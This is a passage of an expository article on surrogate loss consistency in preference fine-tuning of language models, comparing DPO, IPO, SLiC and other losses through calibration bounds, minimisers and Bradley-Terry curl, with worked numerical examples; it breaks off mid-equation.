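# Surrogate loss consistency in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

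## What are preference losses meant to achieve, and what does consistency mean?

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. For each comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. The developers then change the model's weights to lower a loss function computed on many such comparisons. They want the model to rank the preferred response first, but the loss they minimise is a smooth function of the model's scores, chosen largely because computers can minimise it. The theory of surrogate loss consistency concerns when minimising this smooth function also produces the correct ranking.

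Statisticians settled much of this for ordinary two-class classification in the 2000s. The application to language models is recent, and two results seem to contradict each other. Both concern Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, find the DPO loss consistent. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that the same loss has no meaningful consistency guarantee for neural networks. "Consistent" can refer to several guarantees of quite different strength, so the term needs to be defined before judging whether the loss is consistent.

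### One comparison

Take a prompt $x$, two responses $y$ and $y'$, and a label $w$, which equals $+1$ if the annotator preferred $y$ and $-1$ if the annotator preferred $y'$. Annotators disagree with each other, so the label is random. The preference probability is the chance that it favours $y$:

$$\eta(x,y,y') = P(w = +1 \mid x, y, y').$$

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines the same quantity in terms of the data, as the share of comparisons of this pair under this prompt that $y$ won. The definition does not depend on why annotators prefer one response to the other. If 60 per cent of them prefer $y$, then $\eta = 0.6$.

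A model assigns a single numerical score $s(x,y)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The sign of the score difference $u = s(x,y) - s(x,y')$ is the predicted preference between $y$ and $y'$. The ranking error is the probability that this sign disagrees with the label.

No model can bring the ranking error to zero when annotators disagree. On the pair where 60 per cent of annotators prefer $y$, even the better prediction, $y$, is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The lowest achievable ranking error is therefore the average of $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$ over all pairs. Wills and colleagues give half credit for a tie ($u = 0$), while Mohri and Zhong count it as a prediction for $y$.

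Gradient descent cannot minimise the ranking error, because the error on a single comparison is a step function, equal to 1 when the order is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the preferred response trails by 3 points and a small change in the weights cuts the deficit to 2.9, the error stays at 1. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so the gradient does not show which way to adjust the weights. The difficulty extends beyond gradient methods. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that directly minimising the number of errors is computationally intractable for many classes of functions.

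A surrogate loss $\Phi(wu)$ replaces the step with something gradient descent can work on. The product $wu$ is positive when the predicted order matches the label and negative when it does not. The logistic loss, the usual choice, is

$$\Phi(wu) = \log(1 + e^{-wu}).$$

Cutting the deficit from 3 to 2.9 now lowers the loss from about 3.05 to 2.95, which gives the optimiser a direction. But the replacement also assigns a loss of about 0.13 to a pair already in the right order with a lead of 2, so training keeps widening the gap even though this doesn't change the ranking error.

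### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe. Developers take a language model already fine-tuned on good demonstrations and add a final linear layer that outputs one number, the reward $r(x,y)$. They train this network on the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high reward.

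The training of the reward model rests on an assumption about annotators, the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, each response has a latent reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the preference probability depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$\eta(x,y,y') = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The reward difference is thus the logarithm of the odds. A 60 per cent preference corresponds to a difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and a 99 per cent preference to about 4.6. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. If the assumption holds, the logistic loss on the reward difference is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation.

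The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the preference probabilities for some pairs determine those for others. If annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.6, then under the model they must prefer A to C with probability about 0.69.

DPO dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the objective that the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF maximises. For each prompt it is

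$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed model, normally the one from which fine-tuning starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

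This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it expensive even to estimate, and for that reason the formula is of little direct use. But one can solve it for the reward:

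$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the term cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from the other:

$$u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}.$$

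Putting this $u$ into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss. Each of the two terms is an implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. The language model supplies its own scores, and developers can train it on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling from it along the way. (Mohri and Zhong put $\beta$ inside the loss instead of the score, a difference of notation only.)

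Wills and colleagues point out that the sign of $u$ depends on how the probability of each response has changed relative to the reference policy, not on the raw probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives $y$ a probability of 1 per cent and $y'$ a probability of 10 per cent, and fine-tuning raises $y$ to 2 per cent while leaving $y'$ unchanged. Then $u = \beta \log 2$, which is positive, so the model ranks $y$ first by the DPO criterion, but it still produces $y'$ five times as often. Both probabilities can even fall and $u$ will still be positive, as long as that of $y'$ falls by the larger factor. A guarantee about ranking error for DPO therefore applies to this relative shift, and Wills and colleagues do not present it as a guarantee about the quality of the model's output.

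### What "consistent" can mean

Risk is expected loss. The ranking error, written $R(s)$, is the risk under the step-shaped loss, and the surrogate risk is $R_\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(wu)]$. Excess risk is the risk of a given model minus the lowest risk attainable. It therefore depends on which functions are considered, which may be all functions or only those in some class $H$, such as the scoring functions that a particular network can represent.

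These are expectations over the whole population of comparisons, not averages over a training set. Bartlett and colleagues distinguish the errors caused by a finite sample, a limited class of functions, and the use of a surrogate. Consistency concerns the third. Collecting more comparisons will not fix a loss that leads to the wrong order even with unlimited data.

**The minimiser has the right order.** For one pair and any number $u$, the expected surrogate loss is $\eta\,\Phi(u) + (1-\eta)\,\Phi(-u)$. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than one half, restricting $u$ to zero or the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest attainable value. For the logistic loss on the 60 per cent pair, the lowest value is 0.673 overall and 0.693 when $u \le 0$. The difference of 0.020 is small, but any positive difference is enough for this pair to meet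 the condition.

Wills and colleagues state the corresponding result for preferences, which is that every function that minimises the logistic risk also has the lowest possible ranking error. They correctly present this as a standard fact about the logistic loss, but it is weak in practice because it describes exact minimisers, which training never finds.

**Small excess surrogate risk means small excess ranking error.** Something has to cover models that come close. Bartlett and colleagues prove an inequality of the form

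$$\psi\big(\text{excess ranking error}\big) \le \text{excess surrogate risk},$$

where $\psi$ is a non-decreasing function that one can compute from the loss. The bound has content exactly when the loss is classification-calibrated. For the logistic loss, Wills and colleagues give the version

$$\text{excess ranking error} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess logistic risk}}.$$

The bound is nearly tight for the 60 per cent pair. A model whose margin is just on the wrong side of zero has an excess logistic risk of about 0.0201, which bounds its excess ranking error at 0.2007. Its actual excess ranking error is 0.2, since it is wrong 60 per cent of the time instead of 40.

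Because of the square root, the guarantee requires a very small excess logistic risk. It must be at most 0.005 to ensure a ranking error within 10 percentage points of the best possible, and at most 0.00005 to ensure one within 1 point. A better proof would not relax this requirement much, because *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) shows that the best possible bound grows as a square root near zero for a broad family of smooth convex losses. Piecewise linear losses have bounds that grow linearly.

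Much of the literature uses Bayes-consistency, which is the same idea without a rate. A loss is Bayes-consistent if the excess error on the real target goes to zero whenever the excess surrogate risk does. In two-class classification over all measurable functions, this holds exactly when the loss is classification-calibrated, as Zhong (2025) recalls in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*.

**The bound holds within a restricted class.** A developer's choice of architecture limits which scores a model can produce, so guarantees that compare the model with the best function of any kind may have little bearing on what training achieves. Mao and colleagues cite work by Long and Servedio from 2013 in which minimising a Bayes-consistent loss over a restricted class can leave a constant error, while minimising an inconsistent loss brings the error close to zero.

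An $H$-consistency bound therefore measures both excesses against the best member of $H$. Writing $R^*(H)$ and $R_\Phi^*(H)$ for the lowest ranking error and surrogate risk within the class, it has the form

$$R(s) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\Phi(s) - R_\Phi^*(H) + M_\Phi(H)\big)$$

for every $s$ in $H$ and every distribution of comparisons, with $\Gamma$ a non-decreasing function. To be useful, $\Gamma$ must go to zero at zero. Ranking error never exceeds 1, so a bound with $\Gamma(0) \ge 1$ excludes nothing, and this is the sort of failure that Mohri and Zhong prove. Wills and colleagues, by contrast, prove their consistency results with all functions of the prompt and the two responses in competition.

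The two $M$ terms are minimizability gaps. A model has to use one function for every pair. If it could pick the most suitable member of $H$ afresh for each pair, its expected loss would usually be lower, and the gap is the difference:

$$M_\Phi(H) = \inf_{s \in H} \mathbb{E}\big[C_\Phi(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{s \in H} C_\Phi(s)\Big],$$

where $C_\Phi(s)$ is the expected surrogate loss of $s$ on a given pair. $M(H)$ is the same thing for the ranking error. Imagine a class with only two scoring functions and a world with two equally common pairs. One function has a loss of 0.1 on the first pair and 1.1 on the second, and the other function has these losses the other way round. Either function averages 0.6. Choosing pair by pair would give 0.1, so the gap is 0.5.

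The gap is never negative, and training cannot shrink it because it depends on the class and the data, not on the trained model. Even if training reaches the lowest surrogate risk in $H$, the bound permits an excess ranking error of up to $\Gamma(M_\Phi(H)) - M(H)$. Mao and colleagues do not regard this as a weakness of their method. For linear models, for instance, minimising the surrogate within the class is well known not to always minimise the classification error.

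Mohri and Zhong show that the gap is zero for the logistic loss if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and $H$ contains the true reward. The gap is also zero if $H$ contains all functions, and the $H$-consistency bound then reduces to the excess-risk bound above. For preferences, "all functions" has to mean that the model can assign any preference to each pair, whatever it assigns to other pairs. A model that gives each response one score, as reward models and DPO do, is more restricted than that, however large it is.

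### Two senses of "calibration"

Classification calibration is a property of a loss and concerns only which response ranks first. In forecasting, and in most discussion of language models, "calibration" instead means probability calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated in this sense, annotators agree with 99 per cent of the preferences to which it assigns a probability of 0.99.

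A model may assign a probability of 0.99 to the preference whose true probability is 0.6. It then ranks the pair correctly, with zero excess ranking error, but overstates the strength of the preference, giving a score difference of 4.6 when the true log-odds are 0.41. The size of the score difference matters in RLHF because the policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. In the formula for $\pi_r$, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

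The logistic loss is a proper loss, meaning that reporting the true probability minimises it in expectation. Its exact minimiser on a freely judged pair therefore gets both the order and the strength right. Pukdee and colleagues make the same point about the Bradley-Terry objective as a whole: minimising it amounts to bringing the model's preference probabilities as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those in the data. Away from the minimum, order and strength can come apart in a rather uncomfortable way. On the 60 per cent pair:

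| Probability the model assigns to $y$ | Order | Expected logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | right | 0.673 |
| 0.49 | wrong | 0.697 |
| 0.99 | right | 1.848 |

The model with the wrong order has a much lower loss than the overconfident model with the right order. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, under which a small excess surrogate risk implies a small excess ranking error. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lower logistic loss may therefore pick the one that ranks worse.

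## Which losses pick the preferred response when each pair is judged freely?

Suppose that a model could assign any score difference to any pair, whatever it assigned to the others. Its predictor would then be an arbitrary function of the prompt and the two responses. Minimising the surrogate risk would break up into a separate problem for each pair, which is to choose the number $u$ that minimises

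$$C_\eta(u) = \eta\,\Phi(u) + (1-\eta)\,\Phi(-u).$$

Reward models and DPO policies give each response one score, so they cannot order each pair independently of the others. Assuming that they can is still a good place to start, because any wrong order that remains must then come from the loss.

Many fine-tuning methods differ mainly in their choice of $\Phi$. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives a family of these methods by applying losses from binary classification to DPO's score difference. The logistic loss gives DPO. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-u)$, gives SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) without the supervised term in the original method. The squared loss, $(1-u)^2$, gives IPO (Identity Preference Optimization). The same approach also yields losses that no fine-tuning method had used, such as the exponential loss $e^{-u}$ from boosting.

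### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. Its shape elsewhere does not affect whether it is calibrated.

The condition is enough because the expected loss $C_\eta$ is convex and its slope at $u = 0$ is $(2\eta - 1)\,\Phi'(0)$. If most annotators prefer $y$, then $2\eta - 1$ is positive and, since $\Phi'(0)$ is negative, the slope is negative. A small positive $u$ therefore gives a lower expected loss than $u = 0$, while convexity ensures that every negative $u$ gives a higher one. The lowest expected loss over $u \le 0$ is thus at $u = 0$, and some $u > 0$ does strictly better. If most annotators prefer $y'$, the same argument applies with the signs reversed.

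The shape of the curve away from zero matters little. The squared loss, for example, meets the condition because its slope at zero is $-2$, even though the loss rises again beyond $u = 1$. A correctly ordered pair with a lead of 3 therefore incurs a loss of 4, the same as a pair in the wrong order by 1.

It is less obvious why the loss must be differentiable. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this with a loss equal to $e^{-2u}$ for $u \le 0$ and $e^{-u}$ for $u > 0$. This function is strictly convex and always decreasing, and it never falls below the step function that counts ranking errors. Its only defect is a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from $-2$ to $-1$. On a pair where 60 per cent of annotators prefer $y$, increasing $u$ from zero raises the expected loss at a rate of $-0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 0.2$. Decreasing $u$ from zero also raises it, at a rate of $0.6 \times 2 -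 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$. The expected loss is therefore lowest at zero, where the two responses tie. The same happens for every preference probability between one third and two thirds, so annotators have to agree by more than two to one before this loss separates the responses.

Minimizing a surrogate that is an upper bound on the error guarantees a small error only if the surrogate risk can get close to zero. Disagreement between annotators keeps that risk well above zero, so a surrogate can be an upper bound and still fail, as the kinked loss does.

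A kink away from $u = 0$ does no harm. The hinge loss has its kink at $u = 1$ and a slope of $-1$ at zero. Removing the constant would give $\max(0, -u)$, which has its kink at zero, and a model could then reach a loss of exactly zero by giving all responses the same score.

Tang and colleagues impose the same slope condition on every loss in their family, citing the classical result that it yields the right sign for a predictor that judges each pair freely. They only conjecture that some of this carries over to models with one score per response. They mistakenly count the Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{u})^2$, among their convex losses. It lies between 0 and 1, and a convex function on the whole line is unbounded unless it is constant. The slope test therefore doesn't cover the Savage loss, but a direct calculation shows that it also yields the right sign.

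### How large the minimising score difference is

Losses that agree on the sign can disagree a great deal on the size. For a differentiable loss, setting the slope of $C_\eta$ to zero gives $\eta\,\Phi'(u) = (1-\eta)\,\Phi'(-u)$, which rearranges to

$$\eta = \frac{\Phi'(-u)}{\Phi'(u) + \Phi'(-u)}.$$

If the right-hand side takes a different value for each $u$, one can compute the preference probability from the minimising score difference.

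For the logistic loss, the right-hand side is $\sigma(u)$, so the minimiser is the log-odds, $u = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, as Wills and colleagues also derive. For the exponential loss, the right-hand side is $\sigma(2u)$, so the minimiser is half the log-odds. For the squared loss, the expected loss is $1 - 2(2\eta-1)u + u^2$, which is smallest at $u = 2\eta - 1$. If the squared loss uses a target $c$ instead of 1, the minimiser is $c(2\eta-1)$.

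The hinge loss needs a separate argument because of its kink. Between $-1$ and $1$ the expected loss is the straight line $1 - (2\eta-1)u$, and outside that interval it rises (or stays flat, if annotators are unanimous). The minimum is therefore at $+1$ if most annotators prefer $y$ and at $-1$ if most prefer $y'$. A 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference lead to the same score difference.

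Bartlett and colleagues also solve the case of $|1-u|^p$ for any $p > 1$, a family that connects the squared loss and the hinge loss. On the 60 per cent pair, the minimiser is 0.2 at $p = 2$, which is the squared loss, and 0.97 at $p = 1.1$. As $p$ approaches 1, the minimiser approaches the hinge loss's minimiser of 1.

Bounded losses cannot be convex, but several are still classification-calibrated. With the Savage loss, if the model assigns probability $q = \sigma(u)$ to $y$, the expected loss is $\eta(1-q)^2 + (1-\eta)q^2$, which is the expected squared error of $q$. Its minimum is at $q = \eta$, so the Savage loss has the same minimiser as the DPO loss.

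Generalised cross-entropy is a bounded loss from work on classification with unreliable labels. Applied to a pair, it is

$$\Phi(u) = \frac{1 - \sigma(u)^a}{a}, \qquad 0 < a < 1.$$

Let $q$ be the model's probability that the first response is preferred, and $\eta$ the true probability. When the first response is preferred, the loss is $(1-q^a)/a$, which never exceeds $1/a$ and approaches the logistic loss as $a$ shrinks to zero. Minimising the expected loss means maximising $\eta q^a + (1-\eta)(1-q)^a$, so the best $q$ satisfies $\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1-a} = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. Taking logarithms shows that the optimal score difference is the true log-odds divided by $1-a$. With $a = 0.5$, it is twice as large as under the logistic loss.

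At $a = 1$ the formula becomes the sigmoid loss, $1 - \sigma(u)$, and the divisor is zero. The expected loss is then a straight line in $q$, so it keeps falling as $u$ grows and never reaches a minimum, however narrow the majority. Bartlett and colleagues, who write this loss with a hyperbolic tangent, show that it is still classification-calibrated, because their definition compares lowest attainable values and does not need a minimiser to exist. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes losses of this type for fine-tuning, under the name SymPO, because of how they behave when labels are wrong.

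The table gives the minimising score difference in general and for pairs on which 60 and 90 per cent of annotators prefer $y$.

| Loss | Method | Minimising $u$ | At $\eta = 0.6$ | At $\eta = 0.9$ | Right order? | $\eta$ from $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO, reward models | log-odds | 0.41 | 2.20 | yes | $\sigma(u)$ |
| Hinge | SLiC | $\pm 1$ | 1 | 1 | yes | impossible |
| Squared | IPO | $2\eta - 1$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | yes | $(1+u)/2$ |
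| Exponential | none | half the log-odds | 0.20 | 1.10 | yes | $\sigma(2u)$ |
| Savage | none | log-odds | 0.41 | 2.20 | yes | $\sigma(u)$ |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $a = 0.5$ | none | twice the log-odds | 0.81 | 4.39 | yes | $\sigma(u/2)$ |
| Sigmoid | SymPO | none (grows without limit) | $+\infty$ | $+\infty$ | yes | impossible |
| Kinked exponential | none | 0 for $\eta$ from 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 | 0.50 | no | only outside that range |

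The last column matters to anyone who reads probabilities off a fine-tuned model. Passing the score difference through the sigmoid, a habit that comes from DPO and reward modelling, is correct only for losses whose minimiser is the log-odds. Applied to an exact IPO minimiser, the sigmoid turns preferences of 60 and 90 per cent into 55 and 69 per cent. With generalised cross-entropy at $a = 0.5$, it turns them into 69 and 99 per cent. The original probabilities can be recovered in both cases by inverting the right function, but they can't be recovered from the hinge loss minimiser.

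In the theory of proper losses, a loss with a recoverable probability is a composite of a strictly proper loss on probabilities and an increasing function that converts scores into probabilities. *DPO Unchained* (2025) uses this structure to generalise DPO. Its theorem constructs a strictly proper loss that connects any strictly increasing function used in place of the logistic loss with any strictly increasing map from scores to probabilities.

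For some purposes, it is enough for the implicit rewards to put responses in the right order. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if these rewards rank all responses as the true reward does, the policy earns a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. The result holds under mild conditions, such as a reference policy that gives every response some probability, but it does not give the size of the improvement.

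### What the size means for the policy

The score difference already contains $\beta$, so dividing it by $\beta$ gives how far the policy moves from the reference policy. For DPO's minimiser, this change in the log-ratio is the log-odds divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact DPO minimiser multiplies the reference policy's odds of $y$ over $y'$ by about 58 on the 60 per cent pair and by about 3.5 billion on the 90 per cent pair. IPO's minimiser multiplies them by about 7 and 3,000, and SLiC's by about 22,000 on both pairs. All three order both pairs correctly.

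When annotators are unanimous, the logistic loss has no finite minimiser. Tang and colleagues note that minimising it pushes the score difference towards infinity, whereas raising the difference above 1 does not further reduce the hinge or squared loss. They connect this to the failure of DPO that motivated IPO. If each pair appears only once in a training set, every pair is unanimous in the data. A free predictor fitted to such data with the logistic loss would push every score difference to infinity, in the direction of one annotator's choice. The minimisers in the table are for the whole population of comparisons, not for a training set like this.

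The choice of loss matters much less close to the reference policy. When Tang and colleagues expand a general smooth loss to second order around $u = 0$, they get the squared loss with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta\,\Phi''(0)/|\Phi'(0)|$. For the logistic loss this ratio is one half, so DPO behaves like IPO with half the $\beta$. The minimisers nearly match when preferences are weak. On the 60 per cent pair, DPO changes the log-ratio by $0.41/\beta$ and the matching IPO changes it by $0.40/\beta$. On the 90 per cent pair the changes are $2.20/\beta$ and $1.60/\beta$, and the gap keeps growing as preferences get stronger.

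Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained policies on a summarisation task, varying both the loss and $\beta$, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The losses reached similar peak performance, with $\beta$ at about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version and mostly about 10 for the others. Much of the apparent difference between losses at a fixed $\beta$ may therefore be a difference in scale.

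### A bound for models that come close

When a model only comes close to minimizing the logistic loss, its excess ranking error is at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess logistic risk}}$. Wills and colleagues don't claim this bound is new, but their short proof shows where it is tight and where it is loose.

Start with a single pair and let $q = \sigma(u)$ again be the probability that the model assigns to $y$. The expected logistic loss is $-\eta\log q - (1-\eta)\log(1-q)$, and it is lowest at $q = \eta$. Subtracting the lowest value leaves

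$$\eta\log\frac{\eta}{q} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-q},$$

which is the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the stated one. Call it $K$. The excess logistic risk is the average of $K$ over all pairs.

Next, compare the ranking error with the error in the stated probability. If the model orders the pair correctly, its excess ranking error is zero. If it orders the pair wrongly, the excess is $|2\eta - 1|$, twice the distance from $\eta$ to one half. In that case $q$ lies on the other side of one half, so $\eta$ is at least as far from $q$ as from one half. A tie, with half credit, costs $|\eta - \tfrac12|$, which equals $|\eta - q|$. In every case

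$$\text{excess ranking error on the pair} \le 2\,|\eta - q|.$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence. For a two-way outcome, it gives $|\eta - q| \le \sqrt{K/2}$, so the excess ranking error on the pair is at most $2\sqrt{K/2} = \sqrt{2K}$.

The excess ranking error is at most the average of $\sqrt{2K}$ over pairs. Since the square root is concave, this average is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}[K]}$ by Jensen's inequality.

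The guarantee allows an excess ranking error of up to 0.14 when the excess logistic risk is 0.01, which is a lot for a model that appears to fit well. If the best possible predictor is wrong on 25 per cent of comparisons, the fitted model could be wrong on as many as 39 per cent.

A tighter proof could not improve the figure much. If 57 per cent of annotators prefer $y$ on every pair, a model that scores $y'$ slightly higher each time has an excess logistic risk of 0.0098 and an excess ranking error of exactly 0.14.

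For other populations, the excess error can be far below the bound. If all the excess risk sits on 1 per cent of pairs, with $K = 1$ on each, the average is still 0.01 and the bound still allows 0.14, but misordering those pairs can add at most 0.01 to the error. The bound is loose here because of the averaging step, which is tight only when the excess risk is spread evenly. Overconfidence also loosens the bound. If a model assigns 99 per cent probability to a response that is preferred 60 per cent of the time, $K = 1.18$, so the bound permits an excess error of 1.53 and rules out nothing, even though the model orders the pair correctly.

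### The same bound for other losses

Bartlett and colleagues give a general formula. For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, an excess ranking error of $\theta$ requires an excess surrogate risk of at least

$$\psi(\theta) = \Phi(0) - \min_u C_\eta(u), \qquad \eta = \frac{1+\theta}{2}.$$

They also prove that no better function of $\theta$ works for all populations. The calculation also works for the Savage loss, even though that loss is not convex.

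| Loss | $\psi(\theta)$ | Excess ranking error permitted by an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\theta$ | 0.01 |
| Squared | $\theta^2$ | 0.10 |
| Exponential | $1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.14 |
| Logistic | about $\theta^2/2$ for small $\theta$ | 0.14 |
| Savage | $\theta^2/4$ | 0.20 |

The shape of $\psi$ is more informative than the last column, which should not be used to rank the losses. $\psi$ is linear for the hinge loss and close to quadratic near zero for the rest. Multiplying a loss by ten changes the figures in the last column but not the loss's minimiser, and an excess risk of 0.01 may be harder to reach under one loss than under another.

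The hinge has the linear bound, but it is also the loss in this table that discards the preference probability. The two properties are connected. If a loss's minimiser reflects the strength of a preference, it must be close to zero on a nearly tied pair, so slipping to the wrong side adds hardly any loss. For a pair with a 51 per cent preference, moving from the minimiser to zero raises the expected logistic loss by 0.0002. The hinge's minimiser for the same pair is at 1, and moving to zero raises the expected hinge loss by 0.02, a hundred times as much.

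The square root in the logistic bound comes from near-ties, and the bound improves without them. Bartlett and colleagues prove this in general for populations in which few probabilities lie near one half. In the simplest case there are no near-ties, for example because at least 75 per cent of annotators agree on every pair. Each misordered pair then adds at least $\psi(0.5) = 0.131$ in excess logistic risk, so the bound is linear, and the ratio of excess ranking error to excess risk is at most $0.5/0.131 \approx 3.8$. An excess risk of 0.01 permits an excess ranking error of 0.038 instead of 0.14. If the guaranteed agreement is only 60 per cent, the factor is 9.9 and the permitted error is 0.10. It is hard to check whether a dataset meets such a condition when only one annotator has judged each pair, because a single label does not show how many others would have agreed.

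## What changes when every response must have a single score?

When a model can set the score difference for each pair independently, minimising the logistic, squared or hinge loss orders every pair as most annotators do. Reward models and DPO policies must give each response a single score, so the differences for two pairs may determine the difference for a third. Under this restriction, minimising a classification-calibrated loss can produce the wrong order even when single scores could represent the right one.

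### Score differences around a triangle

Fix a prompt and take three responses, A, B and C. Whatever their scores are,

$$(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0,$$

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, then A has to lead C by 3.

For a freely judged pair, the logistic loss has its minimum at the log-odds of the preference, $f^* = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. Single scores can match the log-odds on all three pairs only if these also sum to zero around the triangle. Write $f^*_{AB}$ for the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B. Wills and colleagues call the sum around the triangle the curl:

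$$\mathrm{curl} = f^*_{AB} + f^*_{BC} + f^*_{CA}.$$

Their measure of the overall mismatch, triangle-curl, is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the same distribution:

$$\mathcal{I}(f^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{curl}^2\big].$$

Triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The cancellation above proves one direction. The proof of the other uses the log-odds of $y$ against any fixed reference response $y_0$ as the score of $y$. If every curl is zero, the difference between two responses' scores equals their log-odds. The proof assumes that swapping the two responses turns $\eta$ into $1-\eta$, which rules out a bias towards whichever response comes first. It also assumes that the log-odds have a finite mean square, so annotators can't be unanimous on any pair.

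Preferences can have a large curl without being circular. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time, B to C 95 per cent, and A to C 55 per cent. The majority order is A, B, C. But the log-odds are 0.20, 2.94 and 0.20, so the curl is $0.20 + 2.94 - 0.20 = 2.94$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two rates would imply that annotators prefer A to C 96 per cent of the time. Circular preferences can have a smaller curl. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time, the curl is $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$.

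Annotators who each rank the responses consistently can still produce the 55-55-95 pattern. This happens, for example, if A is a divisive response that 55 per cent of annotators rank above both B and C and 45 per cent rank below both, while 95 per cent prefer B to C. The curl then comes from pooling their rankings.

### A logistic fit that reverses the majority

Suppose all three pairs are equally frequent, and set C's score to zero, since the loss depends only on score differences. Minimising the logistic loss gives scores of about $(0.89, 1.33, 0)$ for A, B and C.

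| Pair | True preference | True log-odds | Fitted score difference | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 0.20 | −0.44 | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 0.20 | 0.89 | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 2.94 | 1.33 | 79% |

At the minimum of the loss, each response's fitted win probabilities must add up to the same total as its true ones, so we can check the fit by comparing these totals. For A, the fitted total is $0.39 + 0.71 = 1.10$ and the true total is $0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10$. Both totals are 1.40 for B and 0.50 for C.

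The fit puts B first, so it is wrong on the pair A and B 55 per cent of the time. Its ranking error is $(0.55 + 0.45 + 0.05)/3 = 0.350$. The majority order has a ranking error of $(0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05)/3 = 0.317$, the lowest any predictor can achieve. Scores of $(2, 1, 0)$ give this order, so the single-score restriction does not itself prevent it. The fit misses this order because its scores have an average logistic loss of 0.595, while any scores that put A level with or above B have a loss of at least 0.606.

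This is consistent with the excess-risk bound. A free predictor would reach a logistic loss of 0.525, so the best single scores have an excess logistic risk of 0.070. The bound therefore allows an excess ranking error of up to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.070} \approx 0.37$, and the actual excess is 0.033. In $H$-consistency terms, the class of all single-score functions has a minimizability gap of 0.070 for the logistic loss and zero for the ranking error.

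The squared loss also puts B first, with scores of $(0.40, 0.60, 0)$. The hinge loss ties A and B. As long as no score difference exceeds 1 in size, the total hinge loss over the three pairs is

$$3 - 0.1(s_A - s_B) - 0.1\,s_A - 0.9\,s_B = 3 - 0.2\,s_A - 0.8\,s_B,$$

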